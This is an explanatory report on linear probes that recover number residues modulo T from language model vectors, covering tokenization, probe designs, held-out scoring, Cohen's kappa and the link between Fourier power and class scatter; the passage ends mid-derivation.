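# Linear probes for numbers modulo T: how they work and what their accuracy shows

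## Residues, number tokens and linear probes

A language model converts text into vectors, the lists of numbers it computes with. A linear probe for numbers modulo T is a simple classifier that researchers train on these vectors to predict the remainder when a number in the text, such as 347, is divided by T. Such probes are used in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested them on eight language models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training). In all eight models, probes predicted the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 almost without error, but for 7 they clearly succeeded only in the largest.

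### Residues and the digits that fix them

The residue of an integer n modulo T, written n mod T, is the remainder when n is divided by the modulus T. For example, 347 mod 10 is 7 because 347 = 34 × 10 + 7, and 347 mod 7 is 4 because 347 = 49 × 7 + 4. The integers in a given range that share a residue form a residue class. For T = 5, the integers from 0 to 19 form five classes of four members each: {0, 5, 10, 15}, {1, 6, 11, 16}, and so on up to {4, 9, 14, 19}. Consecutive integers never share a class, but integers far apart often do, such as 2 and 997, which both have residue 2 modulo 5.

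How many digits of a number are needed to find its residue modulo T depends on the remainders that powers of ten leave when divided by T. For example, 347 is 3 × 100 + 4 × 10 + 7. The moduli 2, 5 and 10 divide both 100 and 10, so the last digit determines the residue. The modulus 4 divides 100 but not 10, so the last two digits are needed. Modulo 3 and modulo 9, both 10 and 100 leave remainder 1, so the digit sum has the same residue as the number. Modulo 7, 10 leaves 3, 100 leaves 2 and 1,000 leaves 6, so each digit has a weight that depends on its place.

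| Modulus T | What fixes the residue of 347 | 347 mod T |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | last digit, 7 | 1 |
| 5 | last digit, 7 | 2 |
| 10 | last digit, 7 | 7 |
| 4 | last two digits, 47 | 3 |
| 8 | last three digits, 347 | 3 |
| 3 | digit sum, 14 | 2 |
| 9 | digit sum, 14 | 5 |
| 7 | weighted sum, 2 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 7 = 25 | 4 |

The digit sum also depends on every digit, but not on the order of the digits. The numbers 347 and 743 have the same residue modulo 9 but different residues modulo 7.

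### From digits to tokens to vectors

A person can find 347 mod 10 by reading the last digit, but a language model may not receive that digit separately. A program called a tokenizer splits the model's input text into chunks, called tokens, and replaces each with an index number. Tokenizers split numbers in different ways. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) studies Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has a single token for each integer from 0 to 999, and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, which has one token per digit and so receives 347 as three tokens instead of one.

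*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen as using single-digit tokens, and OpenAI's recent open models as using tokens of one to three digits. GPT-2 (2019) had no special rule for numbers. Its tokenizer merged strings that were frequent in a body of text. According to Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions*, common numbers and years like 1945 therefore tended to get their own tokens, while rarer numbers were split. Fu and colleagues count 819 of the integers from 0 to 999 as single tokens in GPT-2.

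Tokenization affects how easily a model can find a number's residue. In Mistral 7B, the last token of 347 is the digit 7, so the model can get the residue modulo 2, 5 or 10 by looking up one of ten symbols. Llama 3 receives 347 as a single token with an arbitrary index, which doesn't show the number's last digit. For example, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) gives the Llama 3 index of "9" as 24 and that of "10" as 605, so the even number 10 has an odd index. If Llama 3's vector for 347 encodes that the number ends in 7, the model learned this during training from how the token occurs in text.

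Even Llama 3 splits numbers from 1,000 upwards into several tokens. It groups digits in threes from the left, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45. The tokenizer in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) groups them from the right, which gives 12 and 345. With grouping from the left, the last token of 1234 is 4, which determines the residue modulo 10 but not modulo 4, because that also depends on the tens digit in the previous token. With grouping from the right, the last token of a multi-token number always holds its last three digits, which determine the residue modulo 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10.

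How a tokenizer splits numbers also affects how well a model calculates. Hugging Face trained models of about 1.45 billion parameters that differed mainly in their tokenizers. On three-digit arithmetic problems, the single-digit version scored 26 per cent, against 11 per cent for groups of three from the right and 7 per cent for groups from the left. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that the two kinds of model might also differ internally, because a model with multi-digit tokens has to produce a whole three-digit answer in one step, whereas a single-digit model can leave later digits to later steps. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found that the gap between the two grouping directions narrows in larger models, so the handicap may not be permanent. Anyone who compares probe results between two models should first check how each splits its numbers.

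The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector it learned for that token during training. In the models of about 300 million parameters that Fu and colleagues trained, an embedding has 1,024 coordinates. The embedding of 347 is the same in "page 347" and "347 euros" because the model has not yet used any context.

Context comes in with the layers, the successive stages of computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, describe the standard layer of a transformer (the design behind most current language models) as making two additions to the vector at each token position. Attention brings in information from other positions, which in a model that writes text from left to right means earlier ones. A small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the vector where it stands. Leaving aside some rescaling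 steps, the vector h after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output,

and h(0) is the embedding. The vector after a given layer is the hidden state at that position. For a number with a single token, a researcher can probe the embedding directly. For 12345 in Llama 3 the embedding of the last token covers only the 45, and both Levy and Geva and Fu and colleagues therefore read the hidden state at the last token, some layers in, where attention has had a chance to bring the earlier digits over.

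### What a linear probe does

Suppose, for the sake of a picture, that a model's vectors had just two coordinates, so that every number was a point on a sheet of paper, and take T = 3. Researchers first freeze the model, which means that its parameters stay as they are and the points stay put. Then they train the probe. For each residue r the probe has a pair of weights w(r) and a constant b(r), and for a point v it computes the score

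s(r) = w(r) · v + b(r),

that is, each coordinate times its weight, added up, plus the constant. It does this once per class, and the class with the highest score is its prediction.

Suppose training gives weights of (2, 0) for residue 0, (−1, 1.7) for residue 1 and (−1, −1.7) for residue 2, with all constants zero. If the number 348 sits at the point (1.5, 0.4), its scores are 3.0, −0.82 and −2.18. The probe predicts residue 0, which is correct because 348 is 3 × 116. The border between any two classes lies on the straight line where their scores tie. Here the borders divide the plane into three wedges, one for each residue, and the probe's accuracy is the fraction of points that fall in the wedge for their own residue.

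If a model recorded only the size of each number, as a position along a line, the residues modulo 3 would run 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 along that line. A linear probe divides the space into three regions with straight borders, which cannot pick out every third point. Its accuracy would therefore be little better than chance, however precisely the model recorded size.

Real vectors require the same kind of arithmetic, but more of it. Fu and colleagues use logistic regression, a standard method that converts the scores into probabilities and adjusts the weights until the correct classes get high probabilities. (Other probes are non-linear, or calculate the residue from an angle.) For vectors of 1,024 coordinates and T = 10, the probe has 10,250 adjustable values and at most 1,000 single-token numbers to learn from. It could therefore probably fit its training numbers perfectly even if their labels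 were shuffled.

A probe's accuracy on its training numbers does not show whether it works on other numbers, so researchers score it only on held-out numbers, which they leave out of training. Levy and Geva, whose probes predict the digits of a number, split 2,000 numbers at random into 1,800 for training and 200 for testing. A residue is linearly decodable if a linear probe predicts it on held-out numbers better than a stated baseline.

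The simplest baseline is the chance level, the accuracy of blind guessing. With T classes of equal size, it is 1/T, which is 50 per cent for T = 2, about 14 per cent for T = 7 and 10 per cent for T = 10. The classes are not always exactly equal. For example, the integers from 0 to 999 fall into six classes of 143 and one of 142 modulo 7, but this difference is too small to matter. Because an accuracy of 50 per cent is no better than guessing for T = 2 but five times the chance level for T = 10, researchers usually rescale accuracies with Cohen's kappa before comparing one modulus with another.

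There are two reasons to use a classifier as weak as a linear probe. First, a stronger classifier might work out the remainder itself from other information in the vector, so its success would reveal little about the model. The second reason is theoretical. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in the model's vector space, and how far a vector extends along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, and the weak version covers only some.

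Barez and colleagues see good support for the weak version of the hypothesis and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one, and they treat the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings. Fu and colleagues apply it to remainders. Under the hypothesis, if a model's vectors group numbers by n mod T, a linear probe should be able to find the groups. They test whether it can, and the results vary from model to model.

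### Why residues make a good test case

A number's residue modulo T is exact and takes one division to compute, so researchers can quickly label every number in a model's vocabulary without errors. Much other probing work concerns properties like sentiment or part of speech, where the labels depend on human judgement and people disagree about hard cases.

Even more usefully, residues are defined for every T, so a researcher can change only the modulus and run the probe again with the same model, vectors and training method. Suppose the probe reads residues modulo 10 but fails modulo 7. A mistake in extracting the vectors is unlikely to be the cause, because both runs used the same vectors. A shortage of examples is also an unlikely cause, because each class contains fewer numbers modulo 10 than modulo 7. The digit rules give some idea of how the two tasks differ, since the residue modulo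 10 is the last digit, while the residue modulo 7 depends on a weighted sum of all the digits.

Number embeddings contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 integers, visible as spikes in a Fourier analysis. These patterns suggest that there are vectors that sort numbers by remainder, so there was also a prior reason to look at residues.

The easiest moduli to probe are also the least informative. A number's residue modulo 10 is its last digit, so a probe for T = 10 cannot show whether a model represents remainders or the way numbers are written.

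### Decoding, use and arithmetic

If a probe predicts n mod 10 correctly for nearly all held-out numbers, then the residue can be decoded from the model's vectors. Showing that the model uses the residue, or that it understands something about division, requires separate evidence.

A vector can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Barez and colleagues therefore count "this property is present" among the proper conclusions from a probe, and "the model uses this property" among the improper ones. To show that the model uses a residue, researchers need to edit the vector so that it encodes a different residue, let the model carry on, and check whether its output changes to match. Levy and Geva did something close to this. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts that asked for a number plus zero, altered the part of the hidden state that encoded one of the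 digits, and checked whether only that digit changed in the answer.

Knowing arithmetic means being able to do it, such as adding numbers that did not appear together in the model's training data or giving a remainder on request. Decodable residues are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Last digits might be perfectly decodable from a model's embeddings even though the model gets 347 + 285 wrong. A model might also find the remainder of 347 divided by 7 by writing out the long division, even if its embedding of 347 has no trace of n mod 7.

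Published descriptions sometimes conflate these claims. Fu and colleagues write of models that "learned functional modular arithmetic", but they measured whether a linear probe can recover residues from embeddings. Their separate experiment on how quickly two of their models learn addition bears more directly on the larger claim.

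## How a residue probe is built and scored

To test whether a model's vectors contain residues, a researcher picks a set of numbers, decides where in the model to read their vectors, trains a probe on some of the numbers and scores it on the others. A careless choice at one or two of these steps can produce a near-perfect score that isn't evidence of residues.

### The numbers and the place to read

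The simplest design uses embeddings. For Llama 3, Fu and colleagues look up the embedding of every integer from 0 to 999 and label it with n mod T, which gives 1,000 labeled vectors. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, chose models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 series because they have a single token for each of these integers. Other vocabularies lack some of these tokens. Mamba-2.8B, for example, has only 877 of the 1,000.

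A researcher who probes hidden states also has to choose a prompt, a token position and a layer. Levy and Geva give the model only the number, probe its last token at every layer and average the results from layer 3 onwards. For numbers up to 999,999, Fu and colleagues probe one layer in the middle of the model.

When the prompt is a sum, a hidden state's position limits what it can contain. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) uses prompts of the form "a+b=" and reads the hidden state at the last token of a, at the last token of b and where the model should give its answer. Because attention brings in only earlier tokens, the hidden state at a cannot depend on b, so only the two later hidden states can hold the residue of a + b.

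### Logistic regression

The standard residue probe is the linear classifier of the previous section, with one score s(r) = w(r) · v + b(r) for each residue. Logistic regression turns the scores into probabilities:

p(r) = exp(s(r)) / [exp(s(0)) + exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(T−1))].

In the earlier example with T = 3, the scores for 348 were 3.0, −0.82 and −2.18, which become probabilities of 97.3, 2.1 and 0.5 per cent. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss, where the loss for each number is −log p(correct residue). For 348, whose residue is 0, the loss is 0.03. If the correct residue had been 1, it would have been 3.85.

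If a probe classifies all its training numbers correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further, so the weights would grow without limit. Researchers therefore usually add a penalty on large weights or stop training early.

Logistic regression treats residues as unordered labels, so the vectors for residue 7 can lie near those for residue 8 or far from them, as long as linear boundaries can separate the classes. Only the differences between class scores affect the prediction, so a probe for T classes uses at most T − 1 independent directions, or nine for T = 10.

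### Probes that aim at a circle

Other probes assume that residues are arranged in a circle. Each number n gets a target point

c(n) = (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)).

For T = 10 the ten targets are 36 degrees apart, and residue 9 is next to residue 0. Ridge regression then looks for a matrix W with two rows that brings every Wv(n), the probe's output for number n, close to its target. It minimises

Σ |Wv(n) − c(n)|² + λ|W|²,

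where the sum runs over the training numbers, |W|² is the sum of the squared entries of W, and λ sets how strongly the method penalises large weights. Unlike logistic regression, this problem has an exact solution, which takes one matrix inversion. Barman and colleagues fit ridge probes of this kind with λ = 0.01 for the moduli 2, 5, 10 and 100, and count the residue class nearest to the output as the prediction.

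Suppose the probe outputs (−0.10, −0.60) for 347 with T = 10. The nearest target is (−0.31, −0.95), for residue 7, at a distance of 0.41. The next nearest is (0.31, −0.95), for residue 8, at 0.54. The probe therefore predicts 7, which is correct, even though its output falls well inside the circle.

Levy and Geva fit their circular probe to the same kind of target by least squares, without a penalty term, but decode the output by its angle. The function atan2 takes both coordinates and returns the angle over the full circle, here 260.5 degrees. Multiplying by T/360 gives 7.24, which rounds to 7. A value such as 9.6 rounds to 10, which has to count as 0. Their probes predict every digit of a number n in some base b, and the last digit is n mod b. For example, 347 is 1004 in base 7, and 347 mod 7 is 4. Their last-digit probes are therefore residue probes, but their reported accuracies count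 a prediction as correct only if every digit is right.

The circular probe of Fu and colleagues also maps each vector to two dimensions. It then scales the output to length one and compares it with T anchor directions at angles 0, 2π/T, 4π/T and so on. It predicts the anchor with the highest cosine similarity to the output, which means the smallest angle from it.

For a given W, these decoding rules all pick the same residue. The targets are equally far from the centre, so the nearest target also has the closest angle and the highest cosine. The way training arrives at W can differ, however. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) trains a circular probe for a digit of a sum by penalising the difference between the decoded value and the true digit. If the digit is 0 and the output decodes to 9.9, the angle is off by less than 4 degrees, but the penalty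 is for an error of 9.9. Fitting the two coordinates directly avoids this jump in the penalty.

A circular probe is also a linear classifier. It chooses the residue r with the highest cosine, which is the one with the largest value of c(r) · Wv. For each r, this value is a weighted sum of the coordinates of v, with fixed weights. Unlike in a general linear classifier, the weight vectors of all T classes must lie in one plane. So if a circular probe works on held-out numbers, the residue is linearly decodable.

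Logistic regression can succeed where a least-squares circular probe fails. Suppose a model's vectors had three coordinates, one giving a number's parity and two placing it on a circle by its residue modulo 5. The ten residue classes modulo 10 would then sit at the corners of a pentagonal prism. Logistic regression could separate them perfectly, since a plane can separate any corner of a prism from the others. A least-squares circular probe for T = 10 would find nothing, because neither coordinate of its target correlates with parity or with either coordinate of the modulo 5 circle.

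Sun and colleagues use "linear probe" in a different sense from this report. Their linear probe computes a single value, w · v + b, and rounds it to the nearest digit, so it can work only if the digits lie in order along a line, with 0 and 9 at opposite ends. In their experiments, it did poorly where logistic regression and the circular probe did well, so its failure is not evidence against linear decodability in the sense used here.

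An ordinary classifier that predicts an integer from 0 to 999, rather than just its residue, would need 1,000 classes, and if 42 is held out, its class has no training examples. Kadlčík and colleagues instead give every integer a fixed code made of sines and cosines. Their probe learns to match embeddings to these codes, and 42 has a code even if it wasn't in the training set. Residue probes don't need these codes, because 42 shares its class modulo 10 with 99 other numbers.

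### Neural-network and kernel probes

Some researchers add a probe that can draw curved borders. The usual choice is a small neural network with one hidden layer, which computes its scores as

s = W₂ max(0, W₁v + b₁) + b₂.

Fu and colleagues use 64 hidden units, and Sun and colleagues use 512. With 64 hidden units, 1,024 input coordinates and T = 10, the network has 66,250 parameters, while logistic regression has 10,250.

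The non-linear step, which replaces negative values with zero, lets the borders bend. In the earlier example of a model that records only size, a linear probe for T = 2 could divide the line into two stretches. A network with 64 hidden units could divide it into as many as 66, which is still too few to sort 1,000 alternating even and odd numbers.

Fu and colleagues also use a recursive feature machine, a kernel method that classifies a new vector by its similarity to each training vector. The method is recursive because it repeatedly adjusts which directions count towards similarity.

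Neural network probes are mainly useful for comparison with a linear probe. If the linear probe fails and the neural network probe succeeds, the embedding may contain the residue in a form that linear boundaries can't separate. But the neural network probe may also have calculated the residue itself. Each number has a unique embedding, so a flexible enough probe with enough examples could learn to calculate any property of the number from its embedding.

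Sun and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of calculation for sums. Their network probes recovered the digits of both operands from layer 5 of Google's Gemma 2 2B with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy. Probes for the first digit of the sum did well only in much deeper layers. If the probes were doing the addition themselves, they should have succeeded at layer 5, where the operands were already available. This is reasonable evidence, but the probes for the sum had only 560 training examples. A network probe might fail to learn addition from so few and still learn something simpler, such as a remainder.

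### Why training accuracy is uninformative

A linear probe could probably fit its training numbers even with shuffled labels. Cover's theorem shows when this is certain. It gives the number of ways a flat boundary through the origin can divide p points with N coordinates each into two classes. The points must be in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count, C(p, N), by adding one point at a time. Take any labelling of the first p points that a boundary can separate. If some separating boundary passes through the new point, a slight tilt puts that point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. If no separating boundary passes through it, there is only one. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so the labellings that split in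 two number C(p, N−1). This gives

C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1),

and working it through from a single point gives

C(p, N) = 2 × [binom(p−1, 0) + binom(p−1, 1) + … + binom(p−1, N−1)],

where binom(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. For four points in a plane, the count is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible labellings. The fraction is always one half when there are twice as many points as dimensions, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) also shows. When there are no more points than dimensions, the sum includes every binomial term and comes to 2^(p−1). The count is then 2^p, which is every labelling there is.

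This last case applies to the embeddings. With 1,000 numbers in general position in 1,024 dimensions, a boundary exists for any division into two classes. A probe for T = 10 needs ten such boundaries, each separating one class from the other nine. Every number then gets a positive score for its own class and negative scores for the rest, so the probe classifies all 1,000 correctly, whatever their labels.

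General position is a fairly weak condition. According to *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020), points drawn at random from many common distributions satisfy it with probability 1. But trained embeddings are not random, and *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that points which violate the condition have fewer separable labellings. If all 1,000 embeddings lay in a 400-dimensional subspace, and were in general position within it, the theorem would apply with N = 400. Only about one two-class labelling in ten billion would be separable, so a perfect training score would be remarkable. Researchers would have to check how each model's embeddings are arranged before they could interpret training accuracy, and it is much easier to test the probe on held-out numbers.

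Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, also called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that fit the training points put it in different classes. When the training points don't outnumber the dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. Fitting 900 embeddings perfectly therefore doesn't determine the predicted class of any of the other 100, which depends on which of the many perfect fits the training method finds.

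Cover deliberately excluded cases where points bunch together by category from his analysis. Researchers who use residue probes are looking for this bunching. If the vectors of numbers ending in 7 have something in common, a training method that favors small weights will tend to make the probe rely on it, and the probe will also work on numbers ending in 7 that were not in its training set.

### Splitting by number

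Holding numbers out is simple with embeddings, because each number has only one vector. Fu and colleagues use tenfold cross-validation. They divide the 1,000 numbers into ten groups of 100, train on nine groups, test on the tenth and repeat until every group has been the test set. They do this with three random seeds and average the 30 results.

Hidden states are harder to split into training and test sets, because the same number can occur in many prompts. Barman and colleagues generate 12,000 pairs of operands (a, b) between 0 and 999 and use 75 per cent of the pairs for training and 25 per cent for testing. Each value of a occurs in about 12 pairs, about nine of them in the training set. The chance that a given held-out pair has a value of a missing from the training set is 0.999^9000, or about 1 in 8,000, so probably none of the 3,000 held-out pairs does.

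A probe for a mod 10 could therefore score well by memorising a label for each of the 1,000 operands. This problem is extreme at the last token of a when a comes first in the prompt, because the model computes the same vector there whatever b is. Nearly every test vector is then a copy of a training vector with the same label, so the held-out score is effectively a training score. At the answer position, the vectors differ from pair to pair, but a probe can still use whatever part of them identifies a.

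Memorisation is less of a problem for the residue of a + b. Only about 1 per cent of the held-out pairs also appear in the training set, and a probe can't get the answer by adding memorised scores for each operand. For example, when T = 2, the sum is even if both operands are even or both are odd. A score for a added to a score for b can't be high in both of those cases and low in the other two.

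The remedy is to split the data by number rather than by prompt. A researcher could reserve 250 of the 1,000 integers for testing, train only on pairs whose operands both come from the other 750, and test only on pairs whose operands both come from the 250. Of 12,000 random pairs, about 6,750 would go into training and 750 into testing. The researcher would have to discard the remaining 4,500, which mix the two groups. If the probe's target is the residue of a alone, splitting by a is enough, and every pair can be used.

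### From accuracy to kappa

To compare held-out accuracies across moduli, researchers convert them to Cohen's kappa. scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.cohen_kappa_score*, a function in a widely used Python library, defines it as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the probe's accuracy, or the observed agreement between its predictions and the labels, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the difference between the two, and the denominator is the largest value that difference can take.

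To calculate p_e, multiply the share of numbers that have residue r by the share of predictions that are r, and add up the products over all residues. When the classes are equal in size, the first share is always 1/T. The shares of the predictions add up to 1, so p_e is 1/T whatever the probe predicts. Kappa then becomes

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

which is the formula Fu and colleagues use. To convert a published kappa back, compute

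accuracy = 1/T + κ × (1 − 1/T).

The Transformer of about 300 million parameters that they trained on ordinary text reached κ = 85.4 per cent at T = 10. Its accuracy was therefore 0.1 + 0.854 × 0.9, or 86.9 per cent. The same kappa corresponds to a different accuracy at each modulus, and the lowest possible kappa also varies:

| T | Chance level | Accuracy at κ = 50% | Accuracy at κ = 85.4% | κ if every prediction is wrong |
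|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 92.7% | −100% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 88.3% | −25% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 57.1% | 87.5% | −16.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 86.9% | −11.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% | 85.5% | −1% |

An intermediate kappa can be misleading when T is not prime. Suppose a probe for T = 4 recovers only whether a number is odd or even, and guesses between the two remaining residues. It is right half the time, which gives κ = 33.3 per cent. The Transformer just mentioned scored 34.9 per cent at T = 4, so parity alone could account for nearly all of that result. Similarly, a probe for T = 10 that recovers only the residue modulo 5 reaches κ = 44.4 per cent. Researchers can check for this by counting how many wrong predictions still have the right parity, or the right residue modulo 5.

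### Sampling error and unequal classes

A probe that guesses blindly will rarely score exactly 1/T. If it makes m independent predictions, each correct with probability p, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/m).

For T = 10 and 1,000 held-out predictions, the standard error of chance accuracy is 0.95 percentage points, so about 95 per cent of chance results should fall between 8 and 12 per cent. With 200 predictions, the size of Levy and Geva's test set, the standard error is 2.1 points and the range is 6 to 14 per cent. These errors are slightly larger on the kappa scale because they are divided by 1 − 1/T. The difference is largest for T = 2, where 1,000 predictions give a standard error of 1.6 points in accuracy but 3.2 in kappa.

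The formula is only approximate for cross-validation, since the training sets of different folds overlap. Repeated runs also help less than you might expect. Three seeds over 1,000 embeddings produce 3,000 predictions, but these cover the same 1,000 numbers, and the probe will probably get a number with an unusual embedding wrong all three times.

Reporting only the best of many layers can also make a probe look more accurate than it is. Suppose a researcher probes 32 layers for n mod 10 with 200 held-out numbers, and none of the layers contains the residue. Chance accuracy is 10 per cent, but if the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 14 per cent on average. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so the real figure would be somewhat lower. Choosing the layer on one set of held-out numbers and reporting its accuracy on another is safer. Kadlčík and colleagues keep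 a separate set of this kind to decide when to stop training.

When T does not evenly divide the number of consecutive integers in a dataset, some residue classes have one more member than others. A researcher who wants equal classes can drop the last few integers. For example, shortening the range from 0–999 to 0–993 leaves 142 members in each class modulo 7.

Vocabularies with gaps need more care, because the missing numbers may not be spread evenly over the classes. GPT-2's 819 single-token integers, for example, may include a disproportionate number of round numbers. Suppose they included all 100 multiples of ten and about 80 numbers from each of the other nine classes. A probe that always predicted 0 would then be right 12.2 per cent of the time. The formula with 1/T would give it a kappa of 2.5 per cent, although its predictions don't depend on the vectors. The general formula gives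 zero, because p_e is also 12.2 per cent.

Another option is balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each class and is available in scikit-learn as *sklearn.metrics.balanced_accuracy_score*. The probe that always predicts 0 gets 100 per cent on one class and 0 per cent on the other nine, so it scores 10 per cent, the same as blind guessing when the classes are equal in size.

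## The geometry that makes residue classes linearly separable

A linear probe can recover residues if the vectors in each residue class share a component, and if the differences between members of a class aren't too large compared with it. Researchers often look for this component with Fourier analysis, which picks out patterns that repeat every T integers. Fu and colleagues derived how the strength of such a pattern relates to a probe's accuracy. A trained linear probe fails without the pattern, but even a very strong pattern doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

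### From Fourier power to class means

Write e(n) for the vector of the number n, with n running from 0 to N − 1. The discrete Fourier transform measures how closely these vectors, taken in order, follow a wave of frequency ν:

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn).

The sum runs over all N numbers, and ν is a multiple of 1/N. As n increases, the exponential moves around a circle and returns to its start every 1/ν integers. If a coordinate of e(n) oscillates at the same rate, the terms of the sum reinforce each other, and otherwise they largely cancel. F(ν) has one entry for each coordinate, and its squared length |F(ν)|² is the power at frequency ν. A Fourier spike at period T is a peak in the power at ν = 1/T relative to neighbouring frequencies.

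A pattern that repeats every T integers may not be a smooth wave. The last digit, for example, climbs from 0 to 9 and then drops back to 0. Such a pattern also has power at the harmonics 2/T, 3/T and so on, so Fu and colleagues add all of them up:

Φ_T = |F(1/T)|² + |F(2/T)|² + … + |F((T−1)/T)|².

For T = 10, the harmonic 5/10 is the wave of period 2, and the harmonics 2/10, 4/10, 6/10 and 8/10 make up Φ_5. A model that recorded only whether a number is odd or even would therefore have some power in Φ_10.

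Two matrices describe how the residue classes lie in space. Let μ_r be the class mean for residue r, and μ the mean of all N vectors. The between-class scatter is

S_B = (1/T) Σ (μ_r − μ)(μ_r − μ)ᵀ,

summed over the T residues, and the within-class scatter is

S_W = (1/N) Σ (e(n) − μ_r)(e(n) − μ_r)ᵀ,

summed over the N numbers, where r is the residue of n. For any direction v of length one, vᵀS_B v is the variance of the class means along v, and vᵀS_W v is the variance of the numbers around their own class means. The trace Tr, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, adds up the variance over all coordinates. Tr(S_B) is thus the average squared distance of the class means from μ.

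When T divides N, Fourier power and between-class scatter are the same quantity up to a factor of N:

Tr(S_B) = Φ_T / N.

Fu and colleagues prove this in their Lemma 4, and the argument takes four steps. Adding T to n carries the exponential at frequency ℓ/T through exactly ℓ whole turns, so every number in a residue class gets the same factor, exp(−2πiℓr/T). This means you can add up the vectors class by class. Each class has N/T members, whose vectors sum to (N/T)μ_r, and so

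F(ℓ/T) = (√N/T) Σ μ_r exp(−2πiℓr/T).

The power at the harmonics therefore depends only on the class means. Subtracting μ from each μ_r does not change this power for ℓ from 1 to T − 1, because the factors that multiply μ are spread evenly around the unit circle and sum to zero.

The last step uses Parseval's identity. For any T vectors x_r, the squared lengths of the T sums Σ x_r exp(−2πiℓr/T), one for each ℓ from 0 to T − 1, add up to T Σ|x_r|². With x_r = μ_r − μ, the sum for ℓ = 0 is zero, because the class means deviate from μ by amounts that cancel. The other T − 1 sums give

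Φ_T = (N/T²) × T × Σ|μ_r − μ|² = N × Tr(S_B).

A small example can check the relation between Φ_T and Tr(S_B). Suppose the numbers 0 to 3 have one-coordinate embeddings of 1, 4, 3 and 8, and T = 2. The even numbers have mean 2, the odd numbers have mean 6 and the overall mean is 4, so Tr(S_B) is 4. The only harmonic is F(1/2) = ½(1 − 4 + 3 − 8) = −4, so Φ_2 is 16, which equals N × Tr(S_B) with N = 4. In a remark in the main text, Fu and colleagues print the relation as Φ_T = Tr(S_B)/N, which would make Φ_2 equal to 1.

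The within-class scatter, Tr(S_W), is the total power at the other nonzero frequencies divided by N. In the small case, the power is 5 at frequency 1/4 and 5 at 3/4, so Tr(S_W) is 10/4 = 2.5. This matches the average squared distance of the four numbers from their class means, (1 + 1 + 4 + 4)/4.

With N = 1,000 the identity is exact for T = 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10 but not for 3, 7 or 9, since 1/7, for example, is not a multiple of 1/1,000. Stopping at 993 makes the classes modulo 7 equal in size and the identity exact for T = 7.

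### A strong pattern that no linear classifier can use

Fu and colleagues' Theorem 1 has two parts:

- (i) When the harmonics carry no power, so that Φ_T is zero, S_B is zero too, and "no linear probe can classify n mod T above chance".
- (ii) However large a power C and however small a margin ε you choose, some embeddings have Φ_T > C and yet hold every linear classifier to an accuracy of at most 1/T + ε.

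The claim about S_B in part (i) follows from the identity, because if the average squared distance of the class means from μ is zero, they all equal μ. The claim about probes needs more careful wording, because the decagon below is a counterexample to it as literally stated.

For part (ii), Fu and colleagues construct embeddings with a single coordinate,

e(n) = A(n mod T) + B⌊n/T⌋,

where ⌊n/T⌋ is n/T rounded down. With T = 10 the first term is A times the last digit and the second is B times the rest of the number, so 347 sits at 7A + 34B. Let N be 1,000. Every residue class contains the same values of ⌊n/10⌋, from 0 to 99, so the class mean for residue r is Ar + 49.5B. The class means differ only through A. This gives S_B = 8.25A² and Φ_10 = 8,250A², whatever B is. The within-class scatter depends only on B and is 833.25B².

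If B is tiny, the numbers form ten tight clusters near 0, A, 2A, …, 9A, and a linear classifier separates them perfectly. If B is greater than 9A, all ten numbers from 340 to 349 come before any of those from 350 to 359. The numbers then lie along the line in their natural order, and their residues repeat the sequence 0, 1, 2, …, 9 a hundred times.

A linear classifier can reach an accuracy of at most 10.9 per cent on such a line. Each class's score is a linear function of position, so the highest-scoring class changes at most nine times along the line. The classifier therefore divides the numbers into at most ten stretches and predicts one residue for each. A stretch of L consecutive numbers contains at most (L + 9)/10 with any given residue. Over ten stretches with a total length of 1,000, at most (1,000 + 90)/10 = 109 predictions can be right. One classifier that achieves this predicts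 0 for the numbers 0 to 100, 1 for 101 to 201, and so on up to 8 for 808 to 908 and 9 for 909 to 999.

The proof has a limit that is easy to miss. It makes Φ_10 as large as you like, but a spike is a peak above the neighbouring frequencies, and those depend on B. The embedding can be rewritten as

e(n) = (B/10)n + (A − B/10)(n mod 10).

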